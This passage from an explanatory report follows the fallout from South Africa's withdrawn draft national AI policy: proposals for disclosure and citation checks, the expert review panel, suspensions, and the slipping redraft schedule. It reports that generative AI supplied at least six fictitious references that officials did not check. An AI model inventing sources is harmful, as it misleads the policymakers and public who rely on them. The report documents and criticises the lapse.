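The first is disclosure. A growing number of American federal courts require lawyers to certify whether they used AI in a filing and confirm that they checked every citation. Ndlovu wanted a similar duty for Cabinet submissions and gazetted drafts. This need not take much work. At the end of the African Mirror article, Mashinini takes full responsibility for its contents and states that Claude helped improve the readability of Mashinini's draft. With a note like that in the Gazette, readers would have known where to be careful. But an official who is embarrassed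 about using a chatbot may leave the note out.

Verification does not have this weakness. Ndlovu proposed that someone should confirm that each journal and article exists and that the article supports the claim, and should sign a written record before the document goes to Cabinet. He thought a junior official could do this in an afternoon, which is about right for checking that the sources exist. Apart from the 28 submissions, which the department could find in its own files, there were 39 entries to check, and at five minutes each they would take a little over three hours.

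Checking that a source supports a claim takes much longer, because someone has to read it. For most of this list it would have been impossible, since the text does not show which claims the sources were meant to support. The government could solve this by requiring a footnote for every work in a reference list. Under that rule, the five fakes would have had to come out of the list even if nobody had noticed they were fake.

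Techdirt doubted that rules would help at all, arguing that the people who misuse AI in this way are lazy and uninformed, not malicious, and that regulation is much better at deterring bad intent than at curing ignorance. This is a fair objection to a general law on AI, and to Malatsi's claim that the lapse proved the need for human oversight. It has less force against a verification rule, which works even if the drafter doesn't understand language models, because the official who checks the references only has to know how to look up a journal.

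Ndlovu's last proposal, procurement transparency, would require consultants who write policy for the government to disclose which AI tools they used and how they checked the results. It is aimed at preventing a South African version of the Deloitte affair. The rule might not have prevented this mistake, since the DCDT suspended two of its own officials over the draft, which suggests that the mistake happened inside the department. Adding the rule to a contract would still cost little, and a department would have a stronger case for a refund if the consultant had promised in writing to check the references.

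## Whether to correct the draft or start again

Deleting the known fake references and checking the others would have taken an afternoon, so the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies (DCDT) could have published a corrected draft within weeks. Dirk Brand wanted something close to this. Others thought fixing the references would leave the draft's main faults in place. In May the government instead appointed a panel of experts to review the whole text, and by early December 2026 it had not published a new version.

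### Brand and Rachel Adams on keeping the draft

Currency published Tim Cohen's interview with Brand four days after the withdrawal. Brand called the error "unacceptable" and said the department should consider disciplining those who produced the final document. But he found the substance "quite balanced" and "quite useful", and thought the next step was "to issue it afresh, but the correct version". He wanted the government to take advantage of the considerable attention the mistake had drawn to AI policy.

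Brand did not think the text was perfect. He wanted to combine some of the new institutions, and said the DCDT had not looked closely enough at the role of the Information Regulator, whose work overlaps with AI governance wherever a system uses personal data. He also accepted that the draft lacked a positive vision of what AI could do for the country. These changes would take time. Giving the ombudsperson's work to the Information Regulator, for example, would change who hears complaints and under which law. Brand did not specify which changes should come before republication. The quickest option would have been to fix the references, publish, and consider the other changes during the public comment period, which was meant for such suggestions.

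Brand also defended the DCDT's preference for separate rules for each sector over a single AI law like the European Union's. He thought South Africa could make either approach work, depending on how it used its existing laws.

Rachel Adams was more enthusiastic, writing that "much of this draft policy is very good". She argued that the fake references had damaged the policy's credibility, which depends on accurate evidence, but perhaps not its legitimacy, which comes from the authority of the process and the mandate behind it. Cabinet had approved the draft after several years of consultation, and a faulty bibliography did not undo that. She saw no need "to go back to the drawing board" and wanted the department to verify its sources, tighten its checks, write rules for using AI in drafting, and republish quickly.

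Adams is right about the mandate, because Cabinet's power to make policy does not depend on a reference list. The process is more doubtful. The DCDT had described it as evidence-based, and some of the country's AI specialists said the department had left them out. Adams disclosed that she had taken part in the consultations for years and that experts from her organisation, the Global Center on AI Governance, had helped shape the draft. She knows the process first-hand but also has a reason to think well of it.

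She thinks highly of the draft's substance partly because she compares it with other national strategies. Her organisation runs the Global Index on Responsible AI, and she often sees strategies that endorse ethics but leave out inequality, disability and redress for people harmed by AI. South Africa's draft covered all three. Beharee and de Wet were asking instead whether the provisions would work, since a draft can cover more than most others and still have no money or penalties to back it.

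### The cost of delay

Adams also wanted to move quickly because the government was negotiating with Amazon and Microsoft over large investments in AI. She quoted Nathan-Ross Adams, who had written that each day without a framework "shifts negotiating power to counterparties already transacting without conditions". But he had complained, shortly before the withdrawal, that the draft set no mandatory terms for such investors. If he was right, republishing the same text would have done little to help the negotiators.

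Another reason for urgency, according to the news site /explain/, is that South African institutions already use AI widely. It cited the financial regulators' finding that 52 per cent of banks had adopted AI, mainly for credit scoring, fraud detection and loan approvals, compared with about 8 per cent of insurers. The police use predictive software to track gang violence in parts of the Western Cape, and Vumacam, a private camera network that reads number plates, generates tens of thousands of alerts a day.

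This is a good argument for having rules soon, but a weaker one for saving this draft, which was not binding and would not have introduced requirements for high-risk AI until 2026/27 at the earliest. Malatsi's withdrawal of the draft did not change the legal rights of someone whose bank wrongly refused them a loan in May 2026.

Some lawyers expected much of the text to return. Sadia Rizvi of the law firm Cliffe Dekker Hofmeyr told /explain/ that the AI office and the Superfund were steps in the right direction. A month after the draft was withdrawn, Richards (2026), in *Withdrawal Of South Africa's Draft National Artificial Intelligence Policy*, advised companies to start taking "proactive steps to comply" with it. A company could name someone accountable for its AI systems and test them for bias, but it could hardly comply with the many passages in which the DCDT had listed options without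 choosing one.

### Demands to scrap it

Khusela Diko, the chair of Parliament's communications committee, made the best-known demand for the draft's withdrawal in a post on X that Madhomu reproduced for African Insider. TechCentral reported that she also accused Malatsi of looking for a "scape-bot". The next day, according to /explain/, the study group on communications of her party, the ANC, called the draft a "catastrophic failure of critical thinking and accountability" by the department's leaders. The ANC and the opposition MK Party both wrote formally to demand that Malatsi appear before the committee.

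Diko's demands were closer to Brand's advice than the word "scrap" suggests. She wanted the draft reviewed and then republished, and did not ask for a different kind of policy. The main difference is that Brand already trusted the draft's substance, while Diko wanted it checked first.

Her party, the ANC, was also less of an outsider than it sounded. /explain/ pointed out that it holds most of the seats in the Cabinet that approved the draft. The DA, Malatsi's party, said little. Its spokesperson, Tsholofelo Bodlani, told /explain/ that there was "nothing to defend" because the minister had acted swiftly and within his powers.

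The roughly 70 experts who had been working with the science department had a more substantial grievance. Correcting the bibliography would not have added their knowledge to the policy. However, Cohen wrote that some of the experts whom the department had snubbed wanted the draft corrected and republished, although Brand was the only expert he quoted. Their exclusion is a reason to consult more widely, which can be done without starting again. If the draft had stayed open for comment until 10 June, they could have sent in their objections, but the withdrawal postponed that chance by most of a year.

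De Wet went too far in saying that the draft contained no policy, which would mean there was nothing to correct. The duties to test high-stakes systems for bias and to explain high-risk ones could stay almost unchanged in a redraft. But he had a point about the chapter on regulatory approaches, which the DCDT could not fix by checking alone because it still had decisions to make.

The government never clearly chose between correcting the draft and starting again. In late May, Malatsi told MPs that until the scandal "a reasonable size of the substance of the policy had not been widely contested", according to Mzekandaba (2026), in *Government sets target for 'revised' AI policy*. This is weak evidence that people liked the policy, because the public had had only about two weeks of a two-month comment period, and McLeod, Werksmans, Beharee and Masie had already published objections in that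 time. Ten days later, Cabinet gave a broader reason for the withdrawal, which new references alone would not satisfy. Khumbudzo Ntshavheni said it would allow a "rework" so that the policy "achieves its intended goals", according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026).

### The suspensions and the investigation

The department had suspended two officials by early May, and on 26 May it told MPs that the number so far was two. A TechCentral headline from around early May refers to "two more officials", which could suggest a higher total. The suspensions were precautionary, so they kept the officials away from work during the investigation but were not a finding against them.

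Malatsi was more definite about the cause in May than in April. He told MPs on 12 May that "generative AI was used irresponsibly during the drafting of this policy", TechCentral reported. Two weeks later he admitted a "massive oversight" and a lack of disclosure about the use of AI in compiling the references, according to The Star's *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* (2026).

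The Citizen reported in late May that the investigations were almost complete, but they were still under way in mid-June, according to ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026). No outcome seems to have become public by early December, so South Africans still do not know which tool the drafters used, at what stage they used it, or whether it also wrote parts of the text.

An internal inquiry may not be able to settle who was responsible. The two suspended officials might explain how the references got into the document, but not why none of their superiors noticed. Malatsi had assigned the inquiry to the director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, who runs the department whose checks had failed. His own office had commented on every draft since the first without examining the bibliography.

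The department also adopted an internal policy on responsible AI use and promised to overhaul how it drafts policies. Both measures apply only to the department, whereas Ndlovu had wanted disclosure and verification rules for the whole government. Rendani Mbuvha, an AI expert at the University of the Witwatersrand, argued in The Citizen that policymakers urgently need training in what AI can and cannot do.

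### The expert panel

Malatsi announced the panel on 12 May, while presenting his department's budget of R2.55 billion. The appointments took effect on 1 May, according to the CSIR, the state research council where one member works. The seven members are:

- Benjamin Rosman, the chair, an AI researcher who directs the MIND Institute at Wits
- Vukosi Marivate, who directs the University of Pretoria's institute for data science and AI
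- Alison Gillwald, of the think tank Research ICT Africa and the University of Cape Town
- Heather Irvine, who co-heads the technology sector at the law firm Bowmans
- Tshepo Feela, a member of the National Planning Commission
- Jabu Mtsweni, who heads the CSIR's centre for cyber and information security
- Lufuno Tshikalange, an advocate at Tshikosi Attorneys

They work without pay, and the department covers only costs such as travel and venues, The Citizen reported.

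Under the mandate Mzekandaba describes, the panel first judges whether the withdrawn draft's positions are sound and supported by enough evidence. It then identifies sections to revise, expand or remove, and recommends real publications to replace the fictitious ones. It also answers questions that the minister refers to it. The panel's recommendations go to Malatsi, and a team in the department, rather than the panel, redrafts the text. The panel then gives a final opinion on whether the new text reflects its advice.

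The panel can recommend removals, so it can go well beyond correcting references. It could advise dropping the Superfund, for example. But the minister can reject this advice, and the panel's mandate does not require him to publish it. If he published the panel's final opinion alongside the new draft, readers could see where the department had rejected the panel's advice.

The instruction to replace the fictitious citations is of limited use. News24 counted at least six fakes and named five. The text of the draft cites none of those five, so replacements would have no claims to support. Finding sources for proposals that officials have already written would also repeat what Cohen suspected had happened before, when the policy was written first and the academic support added later. Real sources on the same subjects may also be scarce. Rachel Adams wrote that AI models are more likely to invent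 references on African topics because they have less data about them. The panel could help more by looking for evidence on questions the DCDT left open, such as what an ombudsperson would cost or how often AI harms people who then cannot establish liability.

The panel is independent in that most of its members work outside government, but Rosman said the minister had personally picked and contacted them, according to MyBroadband's *Dream team to fix AI policy blunder in South Africa*. The withdrawn draft also gave Mtsweni's employer a seat on its proposed Regulatory Forum, and Irvine's firm advises companies on AI rules. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field and would matter less if the advice were public. A more practical weakness is that the members are mostly specialists in technology, law and planning, and none appears to work mainly in healthcare or agriculture, two of the three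 sectors in which the DCDT most wanted to use AI.

### The delayed redraft

The schedule that officials gave Parliament in May soon slipped. The latest schedule comes from lawyers at Webber Wentzel, who wrote that the department had confirmed it at one of the firm's events. Their account appeared in *Business risks at the intersection of AI* (Gibson, 2026) on 2 December.

| Step | Schedule in May 2026 | Schedule in December 2026 |
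|---|---|---|
| Panel's advice | July, with the recommendations combined in August | End of September |
| Finished draft | September, with a final panel review in October | End of November |
| Consultation within government | No separate period | December and January |
| Cabinet approval for comment | November or December | By March 2027 |
| Start of public comment | January 2027 | March 2027 or later |

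The lawyers expected public comment to open by March. Van Rooyen (2026), in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*, reported that the draft was due to go to Cabinet by March and that comment would begin only after that. Whitehead (2026), in *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*, also gave March as the earliest date. On 2 December the lawyers still described the end of November as a target, so it is unclear whether the drafting team met it.

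In May, Malatsi wanted a finished policy by 31 March 2027, the end of the financial year. That was already optimistic, because a two-month comment period starting in January would have left almost no time to read the comments. By September, he was promising only to put a new draft before Cabinet by that date. If the public again gets two months to respond, the comment period will end in May 2027 at the earliest, more than a year after Brand urged the government to "get on with it".

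The public cannot see the text, and Parliament has learned little about it. TechCentral and *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* (Whitehead, 2026) both reported that in late November the officials rewriting the policy told the communications committee they had no mandate to brief it. The officials could presumably have explained their progress without handing over the text, which governments often keep confidential until Cabinet has seen it. In May, The Citizen quoted Malatsi as promising Parliament "a prominent role" in finalising the policy. In ITWeb's version of the same remarks, he promised that role to the department, which is closer to what happened.

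The committee can introduce the dedicated AI Act it was considering without the department, because the Constitution allows committees of the National Assembly to introduce bills. Parliament therefore does not have to follow the DCDT's plans. The law firm Michalsons had told clients, in its guide to the withdrawn draft, that South Africa "will not pass a standalone AI Act", which was a reasonable reading of those plans.

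### What the new version may contain

The little that is known about the redraft suggests a mixture of old and new. Gibson's article confirms the plan for guidance and sector strategies and adds that the government would regularly reassess the policy. A TechCentral headline in July had called the plan a "radical rethink", but the withdrawn draft also relied on sector strategies and scheduled them for 2026/27. The real change would be to drop most of the central institutions, and the government has not announced that.

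Rosman, the panel's chair, also expects AI to cost "ridiculous numbers of jobs" and thinks the policy cannot yet fully address this, according to van Rooyen (2026), in *AI will cost 'ridiculous numbers of jobs', says AI policy panel chair*. The DCDT had included job creation in the withdrawn draft's vision statement, and Masie had called the draft's retraining plans inadequate. If the new version repeats the promise of jobs, Rosman's forecast will cast doubt on it.

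### Criticism of the redrafting

Celeste Labuschagne warned in TechCentral on 20 May, eight days after Malatsi announced the panel, that South Africa was "sleepwalking into another AI policy failure". Nobody outside the process can yet judge whether she was right about the text, but the schedule since then partly supports her warning.

Bhaso Ndzendze, a professor of politics at the University of Johannesburg, welcomed the panel. Ndzendze (2026), in *The new national AI policy panel must consider higher education internationalisation*, argued that the withdrawn draft had overlooked how AI affects universities' dealings with institutions abroad, and that the panel should address this. He asked how two universities could run a joint degree if their rules on AI differed, and how South African universities could exchange students with institutions whose rules they did not know. He also asked how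 the South African Qualifications Authority, which evaluates foreign degrees, should treat one that a student might have earned with a chatbot's help.

Universities and the qualifications authority could answer most of these questions without a national policy. A partnership agreement, for example, can state which uses of AI both institutions allow in examinations. Ndzendze's more serious complaint is that the DCDT left the Department of Higher Education and Training out of its list of bodies that would carry out the policy, even though the DCDT wanted a national AI skills strategy covering universities and colleges. The omitted department is responsible for those institutions and would have to do much of the work.

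In August, Malisa-van der Walt (2026) argued in *Credibility is the real challenge facing South Africa's AI policy* that the revised draft would have to win back public trust. Diko made a related case in July at a symposium held by the technology investors Naspers and Prosus. Countries should treat good governance of AI as a strategic advantage, not a constraint on innovation, she said, according to Mzekandaba (2026) in *Parly chairperson touts 'adaptive' regulatory regime*. This puts her at odds with Masie, who wanted infrastructure and incentives first. Diko had called for the draft's withdrawal, but not for less regulation.

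### The response to each criticism

By early December, the government had responded most clearly to the criticism of the draft's sources. Its answer to most of the other complaints depends on a text it has not published.

| Criticism | Position in the withdrawn draft | Government response by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Too many bodies | Seven new bodies alongside existing regulators | No announced decision on which to keep, though sector strategies may reduce the need for them |
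| No funding | No budget for the bodies, with money to follow in 2026/27 | No published costs, and the new draft may reach Cabinet only as that financial year ends |
| Weak enforcement | Duties without penalties, and licences only as an option | A plan for guidance and sector strategies, while a parliamentary committee considers an AI Act |
| Too few incentives for industry | Tax breaks, grants and computing credits without amounts | No new incentives announced for the policy, though Ramaphosa has separately offered old power station sites for data centres |
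| Poor protection of personal data | A promise to apply POPIA, but also a clause treating personal data as a public good | The clause lapsed with the withdrawal, and no replacement is public |
| Few firm decisions | Four regulatory approaches combined, with several further options | The panel can recommend revising or removing any position, but its advice is not public |
| Unchecked sources | At least six fictitious references, of which the five that News24 named are not cited in the text | Two suspensions, an investigation with no published outcome, an internal AI-use policy, and a panel to authenticate the references |
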